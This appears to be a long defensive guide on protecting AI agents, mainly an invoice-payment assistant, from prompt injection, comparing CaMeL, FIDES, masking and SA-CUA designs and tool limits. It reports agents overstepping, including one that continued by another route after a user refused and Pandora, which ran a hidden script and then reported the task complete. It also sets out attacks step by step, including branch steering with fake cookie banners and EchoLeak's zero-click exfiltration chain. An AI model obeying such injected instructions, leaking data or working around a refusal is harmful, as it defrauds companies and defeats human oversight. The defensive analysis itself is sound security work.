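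Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an assistant that handles security alerts, and a faulty plan that breaks each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test demonstrates an additional kind of check but doesn't measure how much safer the combination is. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on a standard set of tasks. Most of the other six depend on facts that exist only when the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file.

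CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, such as one that allows only the actions the request calls for. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified exactly the right actions for 85 of 97 requests. A wrong guess could block a legitimate task or permit an extra action, so a company would do better to write its payment rules by hand.

CaMeLoT tracks where each value comes from but does not evaluate the value itself. It can confirm that the plan includes a duplicate check before the payment, but not that 48,000 euros is the right amount.

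### When the document decides what happens next

The invoice trace works because the same steps suit every invoice. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. In a data-dependent task, the right steps depend on the document's contents. The attachment might turn out to be a credit note or a reminder for a bill the company has already paid, and each needs different handling.

CaMeL's privileged model has to write all the branches in advance, but FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a few permitted answers to a question, such as "invoice", "credit note" or "reminder", and pass its answer to the planner. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy may accept it even though it came from untrusted content.

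Seip and colleagues object that one bit can be enough to send the agent down a path the attacker wants. In the accounts department, for example, "Do the bank details on this invoice match the contract?" is a yes-or-no question, and a false "yes" is all the attacker needs. Restricting the answers limits the attacker to the branches in the plan, but the worst of those branches may still do serious harm. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. To guard against it, code should answer any question it can, and no answer from the quarantined model should allow a check to be skipped. A credit note and an invoice can go down different branches, as long as every branch that ends in a payment compares the bank details with the contract.

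Branches can also leak secrets. Suppose the assistant sends a supplier one standard reply if a rival's price is above 5,000 euros and another if it is below. Neither reply contains the price, but the supplier learns something about it by seeing which reply arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a plan in which this happens even though every value is labeled correctly, because the labels track only values, not branches. FIDES deliberately leaves this gap open. Closing it would mean blocking any action that outsiders can observe once the agent has used a tool that may read confidential data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

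Some requests, such as "do what this letter asks", leave the steps entirely to the document. The system can't plan these steps in advance, and FIDES blocks the consequential ones once the planner has read the letter. The assistant can do the task only if the company first has someone approve the letter's contents, or verifies particular values against an independent source, a process called endorsement.

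An agent may also guess instead of reading the document. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if any bank transaction looked suspicious. The harness had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the agent judged by the amounts alone, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. No untrusted text had influenced the agent and the policy allowed the change, but the agent had decided without the most useful evidence.

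### What the systems achieved, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. They combined each task with every attack in its setting. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 152 cases. FIDES did so in 21 cases without its policy checks and in none with them.

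The paper says that almost all attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, which seems wrong. Its description implies at least 576 combinations, so the success rate was probably no higher than about 26%. The result of zero successful attacks against the full system also depends on how success is defined. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, which the researchers excluded after inspecting them by hand. In general, they excluded attacks that changed only the text the agent passed on, as well as actions that their policies allow. Someone worried about a false account number might have counted some of those.

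The researchers also chose the labels knowing where the attacks would come from. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company has to label its data without that knowledge. Still, the zero is a different kind of result from a filter's low score, because a policy that checks labels gives the same answer however the attacker words the text. Rewriting the attack wouldn't help unless a label or a policy were wrong.

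The price was a large drop in completed tasks, even with no attack under way.

| Tasks completed with GPT-4o | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The paper emphasises FIDES's eight-point gain over an ordinary agent with the same checks. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would care more about the 34 points FIDES loses compared with an agent that has no checks.

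Part of that loss came from GPT-4o, which often mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably plan better, but better planning can't recover tasks that the policy blocks on purpose. In banking, about 44% of the tasks were data-dependent, and many of these required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

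Nikolaou and colleagues recently ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 97 tasks, without attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and CaMeL apparently blocked the remaining 26. In banking, it completed 6 of 16 tasks and blocked 8. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for FIDES because the model and the policies were different.

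In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected systems. The benchmark lets the ordinary agent make payments and delete files without asking, whereas in real use it would usually need a person's approval. The protected agent needs approval only when a step breaks the policy. The researchers also improved FIDES by telling its planner about the labels and policies in advance, so it could avoid opening untrusted variables too early. This raised the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed without human help by up to 9%.

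AgentDojo presents its data as text, so these results don't measure how reliably a quarantined model would read amounts and account numbers from scanned pages.

### Simpler designs for a fixed job

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and describe six patterns, including the dual-model pattern and CaMeL's approach of writing a program first. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

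| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious invoice can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through this model, which never reads it |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each file and returns a simple value, and a final step combines the values | Falsify its own value |
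| Dual model | The quarantined model reads and the privileged model acts | Falsify the values that the plan uses |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's words once the model has turned them into a query | The pattern targets text in the user's request, such as something the clerk pasted in |

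The paper illustrates map-reduce with an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but its author could have achieved the same thing by sending a real invoice.

The accounts department should use this separation whichever pattern it chooses. If one quarantined model reads ten invoices together, text on one could change the amounts it reports for the other nine. With a fresh call for each invoice, an outsider's text can affect only what the model reports for their own invoice.

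For routine invoices, the department may not need a model to write the plan. The steps are the same every time, so a programmer can write the plan once, much like the one in the trace, and use a quarantined model only to read the page. The clerk could no longer ask for anything she likes in her own words, but the company would avoid failures caused by a model writing a bad plan. It could keep a more flexible assistant, without access to the payment tool, for questions about contracts.

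## What changes when the agent works from screenshots?

The invoice trace relied on a payment tool with named fields. Some accounting packages and supplier portals offer no such tool, so a company may turn to a computer-use agent, which looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. Built this way, the accounts-payable assistant could open the mailbox, view the 4,800-euro invoice and fill in the payment form on screen.

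Working from screenshots makes it harder to keep outsiders' content away from the privileged model. A mailbox tool can return the sender, subject and body as separate fields, and the harness can label each one. A screenshot shows the mail program's buttons and outsiders' text in the same image, so the privileged model can't find the buttons without also being exposed to the text.

Actions also become harder to check. The harness can compare `draft_payment("1047", account, 4800)` with a policy because each field has a fixed meaning. A computer-use agent requests something like `click(812, 640)`, which might save a draft, approve a payment or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer.

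Three designs from 2026 keep the split between a privileged and a quarantined model but differ in how much of the screenshot the privileged model receives. In CaMeL for computer use, it receives none of it. In untrusted content masking, it receives everything except marked regions, and in SA-CUA it receives only the regions that a rule classifies as trusted.

### CaMeL for computer use

In January 2026 Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL, which writes a whole program before it reads any untrusted content. Their privileged model never sees the screen. It writes a plan from the user's request alone, with a branch for each situation it expects. A plan for looking something up on a supplier's website might begin like this, in simplified form:

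```
screen = describe_screen()               # quarantined model
if verify(screen, "a cookie banner is visible"):
    click(find("button that closes the cookie banner"))
click(find("link to bank details"))
```

The quarantined model first describes the screen. A second quarantined call compares the description with the planner's prediction, and the interpreter uses the result to choose a branch. The interpreter executes the plan's click only after this check, at coordinates that the quarantined model supplies.

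Writing a plan before seeing the screen takes a lot of code. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, the benchmark with ordinary tools, averaged 52 lines and about four branches. The computer-use plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that didn't run.

The researchers report that the system keeps up to 57% of a frontier agent's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in desktop applications. They tested it on 109 tasks, apparently the ones that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The protected agent solved 62 (57%) when it could try five separate plans for each task, and 31 (28%) on the first try. The lower figure is closer to what an accounts department would get, because an assistant that handles payments can't run five plans to find out which one works.

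### Branch steering

An outsider can't add a step to the finished plan but can mislead the quarantined model, which still selects which branch runs and where the pointer lands. Foerster and colleagues built two working examples of this attack, called branch steering.

The first attack used an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. The quarantined model identified it as one and returned the position of its button, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website, following only steps the planner had written. The attacker could count on the plan including a check for cookie banners because the system prompt tells the planner to handle them routinely. If the same attack worked on the accounts-payable assistant while it was checking a supplier's website, the assistant could read bank details from a copy of the site.

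One cross-check compared the screenshot with the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured description of the page. This worked on static Google advertisements, because the DOM labelled their frame "Advertisement". It failed on HTML5 advertisements, where the attacker could replace that frame with one labelled as a cookie notice. A second cross-check used an independent vision-language model to confirm the result, but it had trouble rejecting fake cookie banners without also rejecting real ones.

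The second attack changed an advertisement's pixels so that the quarantined model gave believable reasoning along with the wrong coordinates. It got past the independent model's check even when the check was strict enough to raise many false alarms. Computing such pixels normally requires access to the quarantined model's internals, so a company whose quarantined model is unpublished is less exposed.

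Foerster and colleagues left out the original CaMeL's policy checks, partly because a policy check can't determine what a bare click will do. Their system therefore shows that a fixed plan by itself rules out unplanned actions but doesn't prevent a planned click from landing in the wrong place.

### Untrusted content masking

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, let the agent look at the page but first remove the outsiders' contributions. Their design works only in a browser:

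1. The website's owner marks the parts of the page that show outsiders' content, such as reviews or messages.
2. Before the agent takes a screenshot, software replaces each marked part with a placeholder such as `merchant-name:3`.
3. If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it names the placeholder, asks a question and chooses a type for the answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one of up to ten options.
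4. A quarantined model reads only that part of the page, and the harness passes on the answer only if it fits the type.
5. If the task needs free text, a person must approve the text before the agent sees it.

Because the agent can see the unmasked parts of the page, it can plan one step at a time and remains nearly as useful. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, three agents did about as well with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Some tasks cost less because the agent had less clutter to look through. On GitLab, a real code-hosting application, the agent could not complete four of the 41 kinds of task without free text.

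The security test used 12 attack goals on GitLab and strengthened versions of the benchmark's attacks, because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The strengthened attacks succeeded in 17% of cases against an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, in 8% against one with a warning in its prompt, and in none against one with masking. With 12 goals, 17% is only about two successes, so the test was too small to show much. The stronger argument for masking is that it keeps the attacker's command from reaching the agent, so the agent can't obey it.

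That argument fails if someone forgets to mark a region. The attack's success rate rose to 6% when only the element containing it was left unmarked. Marking a site by hand took only 15 to 30 rules, but few sites have such marks today.

A model can propose the marks instead, from a copy of the page with all its text removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this for three sites and, by the paper's figures, missed about 7% of the untrusted groups of elements on Booking.com, about 10.5% on GitLab and none on Reddit. Seip and colleagues tested the same approach with two other models on 115 captured pages. One model left 36.7% of untrusted free-text elements visible, and the other left 44.1%. The two papers counted different things on different pages, so their figures aren't comparable, but neither found the complete coverage across all its test pages that a guarantee requires.

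Even when the marks are correct, the values can be false. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to the project "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it queries the quarantined model about each project in turn, "Is this project name dotfiles?", and acts on the first yes. If the model returns a false yes for a project that an attacker planted, the agent invites the colleague to that project instead. The agent could accept a false account number in the same way.

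### SA-CUA: hide everything, then reveal

In October 2026 Seip and colleagues presented SA-CUA, in which the harness reverses the default by hiding all content on the screen except what a rule marks as trusted. A forgotten rule therefore makes the agent less useful but doesn't expose it to an attack. The program's own menus and the browser's address bar stay visible.

The rules refer to the accessibility tree, a description of the elements on the screen that operating systems provide for screen readers. It covers desktop programs such as Thunderbird as well as web pages. The harness derives the rules once for each program or type of page:

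1. A model receives only the site's name and category. It describes who runs the site and where outsiders can post.
2. The model then sees the accessibility tree with every piece of text replaced by its length, and proposes rules, such as one that trusts everything in the top navigation bar.
3. The harness reports how many elements each rule covers, and the model revises the rules.
4. In a final audit, the model reads the page's actual text and removes any rule that covers something the operator didn't write. It can't add rules, so hostile text can't persuade it to trust anything new.

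On 160 hand-labelled screens, rules from GPT-5.6-Luna revealed no untrusted free text. Without the final audit, they would have revealed six pieces. The rules also hid 62% of the content the agent could safely have seen, and rules from a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, hid 77%.

SA-CUA makes two exceptions. The first reveals outsiders' content if the text fits one of 24 fixed patterns, such as a price or a date, because these can't carry a command. The content can still be false. If a supplier's portal displayed 48,000 euros instead of 4,800, the privileged model might treat the figure as trusted. The second exception reveals cookie banners that have the identifiers of known consent software, on the assumption that outsiders can't set those identifiers. But Foerster and colleagues' HTML5 advertisements imitated a cookie frame, so a company should test this exception on sites with advertising.

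### Blocked clicks and endorsement

Hiding regions also gives clicks a meaning that the harness can check. A click takes the trust label of whatever lies under the pointer:

$$\text{allow } click(x,y) \iff \ell_{(x,y)} = T$$

$\ell_{(x,y)}$ is the label of the screen region at $(x,y)$, and $T$ means trusted. The harness blocks clicks on hidden regions and typing into hidden fields. It always allows scrolling because scrolling changes nothing.

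Many tasks still need information from a hidden region. A quarantined model can read it, but the privileged model receives only a variable that conceals the value. The privileged model can pass this variable to the user, but the value must be endorsed before the model can read it or use it in a consequential action.

To endorse a value, a component that hasn't seen it works out what it should be, using only trusted sources such as the user's request, a contact list or an approved website. Ordinary code then checks whether the two values match. An attacker can make this check fail but can't choose a value that passes. Asking another model whether the value looks right would be weaker, because the value could contain text written to persuade that model.

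In one test, the agent had to reply to a colleague, Lisa Wong, with a confidential sales report. The inbox contained a genuine message from her and a newer one from a lookalike address. An ordinary agent sent the report to the impostor. SA-CUA looked up her address in the contact list, revealed only the message from that address, and replied to it.

The accounts department could handle bank details in the same way, by endorsing the account number on the invoice against the supplier's verified record. An endorsement is only as reliable as the source used for it. Seip and colleagues used GitHub as a source for endorsing values, even though outsiders write much of its content, because some of their tasks would otherwise have been impossible.

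If a request leaves everything to the screen, such as "follow the instructions on screen", SA-CUA has nothing to endorse against. It returns the request to the user and asks for a more specific one.

### How well SA-CUA works

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an ordinary computer-use agent and with their own adaptation of CaMeL for computer use. The table gives their results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner.

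| Test | Attacks that succeeded on the ordinary agent | Tasks completed by the ordinary agent | By CaMeL for computer use | By SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task doesn't require reading the injection (42 tasks) | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| The injection poses as a necessary step (65 tasks) | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| The injection swaps in a false value (78 tasks) | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
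| Desktop tasks, no attack (36 tasks) | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Website tasks, no attack (99 tasks) | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against either protected system, with this planner or with GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers had prepared all the injections in advance, so these results don't show how SA-CUA would perform against someone who studied its rules and searched for a gap.

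The paper's main comparison is the 86.2% against 18.5% in the second row, on tasks adapted from the RedTeamCUA benchmark. The wording of the tasks explains some, but not all, of the gap. Judging by the percentages, 14 of the 65 requests were too vague for SA-CUA, which received clearer versions instead. When the request was specific about exactly what to do, CaMeL for computer use completed 37.3% of the tasks and SA-CUA completed 98.7%.

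Many of CaMeL's failures came from planning without seeing the screen. In one run, it typed an installation command into the desktop's search box instead of a terminal, where the command would have worked.

The last two rows matter more for everyday use because most invoices contain no attack. SA-CUA completed only about half as many tasks without an attack as the ordinary agent did. Some failed because the design forbids them. For example, one task asked for a $100 payment to a shop whose account number appeared only in past transactions. SA-CUA couldn't pay because those transactions were untrusted and it had nothing to compare them with. Other tasks failed because the agent couldn't find a button on a mostly black screen before it ran out of turns.

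Email was especially difficult. In the false-value test, SA-CUA completed 83% of the Reddit tasks but only 8% of the Thunderbird tasks, or 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna. In some Thunderbird tasks, which closely resembled accounts department work, the agent had to collect invoices from named suppliers and forward them to a colleague while ignoring a fake invoice from a lookalike domain. No attack succeeded in these tasks, but SA-CUA seldom completed them.

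Endorsement seems to explain only a little of the measured security. The researchers also ran a version without endorsement or blocked clicks, in which the privileged model received the quarantined model's answers directly. This was the closest they came to testing untrusted content masking on the same tasks. Attacks succeeded in about one of the 65 tasks in the second row and three of the 78 in the third, so hiding the text had already stopped most attacks. But the few that got through used false values, which are the main danger for payments.

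In successful runs, SA-CUA's privileged model used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. Most of the extra tokens came from its long instructions, which are the same for every request. Providers discount repeated input, so the cost was about 4.2 times as high.

A company might get comparable protection from a better model. The researchers tested ten of their hardest attacks on Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's standard safeguards, and it resisted all ten and completed every task. Two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which sent the sales report to the impostor both times. Ten tasks are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate, and Opus 5's resistance comes from training and classifiers, which an attacker can keep probing.

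### What SA-CUA takes for granted

SA-CUA needs a list of approved websites and email contacts, which the user draws up once. If that list contains a fraudulent supplier, that supplier's address will pass endorsement.

The design also assumes that nobody takes over a trusted source, such as a supplier's mailbox. A criminal's message from that mailbox would match the contact list, and SA-CUA would reveal it as the supplier's. The match confirms only the sender, so any new account number would still need a separate check.

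Seip and colleagues also state that SA-CUA protects integrity but not confidentiality. It can stop an outsider's text from determining who receives a file, but it doesn't track which information is secret.

### When to use a structured interface instead

If the accounting software has a programming interface, the assistant should use it for payments. A call to `draft_payment` includes the supplier, account and amount. If the assistant clicks instead, the harness has to infer these details from a screenshot or from an accessibility tree, which Seip and colleagues found to be incomplete and sometimes wrong.

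Processing a scanned invoice doesn't require a computer-use agent, because the quarantined model can read the scan as a file, as it did in the invoice trace, and return labelled values for the payment tool.

Piet and colleagues propose giving web agents a typed interface for every site. Nikolić and colleagues object that someone has to build and maintain each interface. The objection is fair for an agent that visits hundreds of sites, but weaker for an accounts department, which might need interfaces only for its mailbox, contract collection and accounting package.

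Screenshots still make sense for systems without an API, such as an old supplier portal. The assistant can look up a delivery date or download a statement there in a separate browser. Because that browser isn't logged in to the bank or the accounting package, a wrong click in it can't draft a payment. The assistant then returns a typed value, which the harness labels as untrusted, like any other value from outside.

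## Which actions need limits, and how can data leave?

A trust label protects the company only if the label and the policy that checks it are both correct. The company should also restrict what each tool can do, to limit the damage from a mistake elsewhere. In its guidance on agents in businesses, OpenAI asks for authorisation controls that keep working even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. For the accounts-payable assistant, that means assuming an invoice has already fooled the model, then working out how much money the model could move and which documents it could send out.

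### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that an attacker can trick an agent into finding private data and sending it out if the agent has three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

The trifecta covers only theft of data. An agent that pays a fraudster may leak nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, widens the properties to include such actions. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

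- **A:** it processes untrusted inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for example by writing a record or making a payment, or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent has to do part of the work in a new session with an empty context, or run under supervision, such as human approval.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called this the best practical advice available but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", even though an agent with A and C can do damage without accessing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters, so an agent without B could change things only in a sandbox or similar environment. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

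The reply answers the objection, but it makes B easy to misread. A payment tool counts as both B and C, so a company that thinks of B as "confidential files" would wrongly approve an agent that reads strangers' invoices and drafts payments.

Starting a new session removes A only if no free text carries over. If the first session writes a summary and the second reads it, the summary can include the attacker's instruction. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false answers, so the harness still has to compare the bank details itself.

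### Splitting the assistant into three parts

The accounts-payable assistant has all three properties. It reads invoices from strangers, it can open contracts and the accounting package, and it can send emails and draft payments. The company can divide the work like this:

| Part | What it is | What it may read | What it may do | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | A VLM without tools | One invoice or contract page per call | Return an amount, account number, invoice number and date | A |
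| Matcher | Ordinary code | The reader's values, supplier records, purchase orders and past invoices | Report a match or list the differences | B |
| Payer | Ordinary code | The matcher's result and the supplier's verified account | Draft one payment and send the clerk a notice from a template | B and C |

None of the three can release a payment or edit a supplier's record. The matcher and the payer also process untrusted input, since the invoice amount is still untrusted when it reaches them. But code that compares two numbers can't execute either one as an instruction.

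The clerk may still want to ask questions about contracts in her own words. A separate chat assistant could answer them in plain text, with read-only access to the contracts and no web or email access, so it would have A and B but not C.

### Limits on each tool

Microsoft's developer guidance recommends giving agents as few privileges as possible and removing each one after use. When the clerk asks the system to pay the 4,800-euro invoice, the harness could issue a credential that allows one draft for supplier 1047 and expires after ten minutes. The credential stays with the payer, and no model has access to it. An attacker who took over that task could create only one draft, whereas a permanent key to the accounting package would expose every supplier.

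Access should be read-only unless a part of the workflow needs to write. This restriction should be set in the permissions of the account that the software uses, because a harness that only hides the "write" function from the model may have a bug that still allows writes.

Fixed recipients limit where money and messages can go. Payments and emails to a supplier should use only the account and address details in its verified record. A template with a few permitted fields keeps other suppliers' prices out of the emails.

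Spending caps need a total as well as a limit per payment. If each payment can be at most $c$, an attacker can cause $n$ payments, and the total cap is $C$, the loss $L$ is limited to

$$L \le \min(n\,c,\; C)$$

With a limit of 5,000 euros per payment, a dishonest supplier could still collect 150,000 euros through 30 invoices. A monthly cap of 10,000 euros for that supplier would limit the loss. The harness has to count drafts still waiting for release toward the cap, or a burst of invoices could exceed it.

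The agent also shouldn't be able to write to the files that hold its instructions, tool list or permissions. Chen and colleagues' OpenClaw attack worked by overwriting one of these files. The harness can run the agent under an account that can't change them, and a person can make any changes. If the agent needs a memory, it should store typed values with their origin instead of free-form notes.

A more flexible agent may need some tools in the same session as untrusted content. In that case, the harness should withdraw the consequential ones as soon as the content enters the model's input, and return them only in a new session with an empty context. The harness has to reject calls to withdrawn tools, because the model can still write them even after the tools' descriptions are removed from the prompt. Meta similarly suggests that an agent could browse the web first and then permanently lose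 the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Such an agent should also lose its write access, since it could otherwise damage those systems without sending anything out.

### How data leaves

Sending an email is the most obvious way to get data out, but there are others. Microsoft (2025) lists images, links, tool calls and covert channels. Search queries and generated code can also carry data to an outside server.

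| Route | How an attacker could use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | The model copies a contract into an email, a web form or a public repository | Fixed recipients and templates |
| Links | The model's answer contains a link with prices in its address, and the clerk clicks on it | Answers in plain text |
| Images | The model's answer contains an image with prices in its address, and the clerk's browser loads it | No automatic loading of images |
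| Search queries | The model includes a secret in a web search or in the address of a page it opens | Queries that code builds from permitted fields |
| Generated code | The model writes a script that sends data to a server | Running code without a network connection |
| Covert channels | The attacker observes whether the assistant takes some action | Fewer actions that outsiders can observe |

Links and images can carry a lot of data. An address of 2,000 characters has room for about 90 German bank account numbers of 22 characters each. A covert channel is much slower. If the attacker can see only whether the assistant did something, each observation reveals one bit, and an unknown 18-digit number takes

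$$\log_2 10^{18} \approx 60$$

observations.

*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* (Park) demonstrates the code route with Pandora, an agent that Trend Micro built for such tests. A researcher uploaded a Word document containing a Python script. After a suitably worded request from the user, Pandora ran the script, which sent data to an outside server, and then replied that the task was complete. Pandora had unrestricted code execution and internet access, so the test is weak evidence of how exposed commercial products are.

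### EchoLeak, step by step

The EchoLeak attack combined several of these weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack from the perspective of Aim Labs, the research team that found it.

1. The attacker sent an email with instructions worded as if for the human recipient. Microsoft's injection classifier let it through, partly because it never mentioned an AI system.
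2. The email was long and repeated the instructions under headings on many workplace topics, such as staff leave. Copilot was therefore likely to retrieve it whatever the employee asked about.
3. When the employee asked such a question, Copilot put the email into the same input as the company's internal data. The instructions made it choose the most sensitive item there and add it to a web address on the attacker's server.
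4. Copilot normally removed external links from its answers, but its filter missed a variant of the formatting language Markdown in which the address is separate from the link text.
5. The attacker used the same variant for an image. The employee's browser tries to load images automatically, so nobody had to click.
6. The browser could load images only from a list of approved sites, which excluded the attacker's server. But the list included Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any address that a request gave it. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams delivered the data to the attacker.

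The attacker also wrote in the email that its "recipient" should not refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. At most, the employee might have noticed a broken image.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

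Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection weaponised to steal data from a production AI system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. In that attack, an email made Copilot hide inbox data in a link that the user had to click. Unlike the earlier attack, EchoLeak needed no click and worked with questions on many topics.

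Reddy and Gujral say that, since Microsoft's repair, Copilot strips the Markdown variant and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside communications out of some Copilot contexts. Cleaning incoming mail alone wouldn't be enough, because the model can compose the outgoing address. Reddy and Gujral also suggest wrapping external text in tags and telling the model not to obey it. This resembles Spotlighting, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

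### Controls on destinations

A company that builds its own workflow can break this chain more reliably at steps 4 to 6 than at step 1. The simplest control is to display the model's answers as plain text. If the clerk needs to see an invoice, the harness inserts the picture from the company's own storage, and the model never writes an image address. Amazon similarly stopped its assistant, Amazon Q for Business, from displaying links after researchers found that the links could leak data. Displaying no links is more reliable than filtering out dangerous ones, because a filter has to recognise every way of writing a dangerous link.

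The harness needs an allowlist for the parts of the workflow that must contact outside servers. The list names the permitted destinations, and the harness blocks all others. Its entries should be as narrow as possible. Copilot's image list allowed every address ending in `sharepoint.com`, including sites that an attacker could set up with their own account. Aim Labs also found a way to get data out through such a site, although the victim had to accept an invitation first.

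An approved site can also pass data on to one that isn't approved. If the site has an open redirect, the harness can apply the same redirect checks it uses for incoming downloads. A proxy, like the Teams service, is harder to catch because the approved server makes the second request itself, so that request doesn't pass through the harness. Before approving a site, a tester should enter the address of a server they control in every field that might accept one, then check whether that server receives a request. If it does, the company should block the service responsible or leave the site off the list.

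These checks have to run wherever the request originates. In an attack called ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail inbox for sensitive data and open a URL containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. A company that uses a hosted agent like this depends on the provider to control outbound requests, and can protect itself mainly by limiting which accounts it connects to the agent.

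### What human approval is worth

Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions, though it warns that users may confirm without looking. The available evidence supports this warning. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people responded to permission prompts for an agent's actions, some of which overreached. Participants in the group that decided on actions as they came up allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions, or 40.3%.

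If two clerks each approved 40.3% of bad actions independently, 16% would get past both. In practice they'd see the same screen and probably make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be higher.

In an early sample of 94 participants, permission rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Only 16 people were in the rule-writing group, and the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. Still, the result is a reason to have security staff, rather than each clerk, write the payment rules.

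*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run.

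A history of approvals is also poor evidence that someone trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software practitioners who keep clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. The harness should therefore enforce a refusal as a ban on the outcome, not just on one tool call. If a user refuses a payment to an account, for example, the harness should block any payment to that account.

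The company can reduce fatigue by asking less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The harness blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The accounts department could block all changes to supplier records, allow drafts that match both the verified account and the purchase order, and ask the clerk about the other drafts. If 5% of 40 daily invoices didn't match, she'd get two prompts a day instead of 40.

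Some products let software make more of these decisions. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for its coding agent, Claude Code, partly to reduce approval fatigue, and made it the default for several subscription plans in 2026. Auto mode may be better than a person who approves everything, but it isn't a fixed limit, so a payment shouldn't depend on it.

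When the clerk does get a prompt, the screen needs to show her what would change. Suppose the reader has returned 48,000 euros instead of 4,800:

| Field | Value in the draft | Source | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 1047 | The clerk's request | Same as the purchase order |
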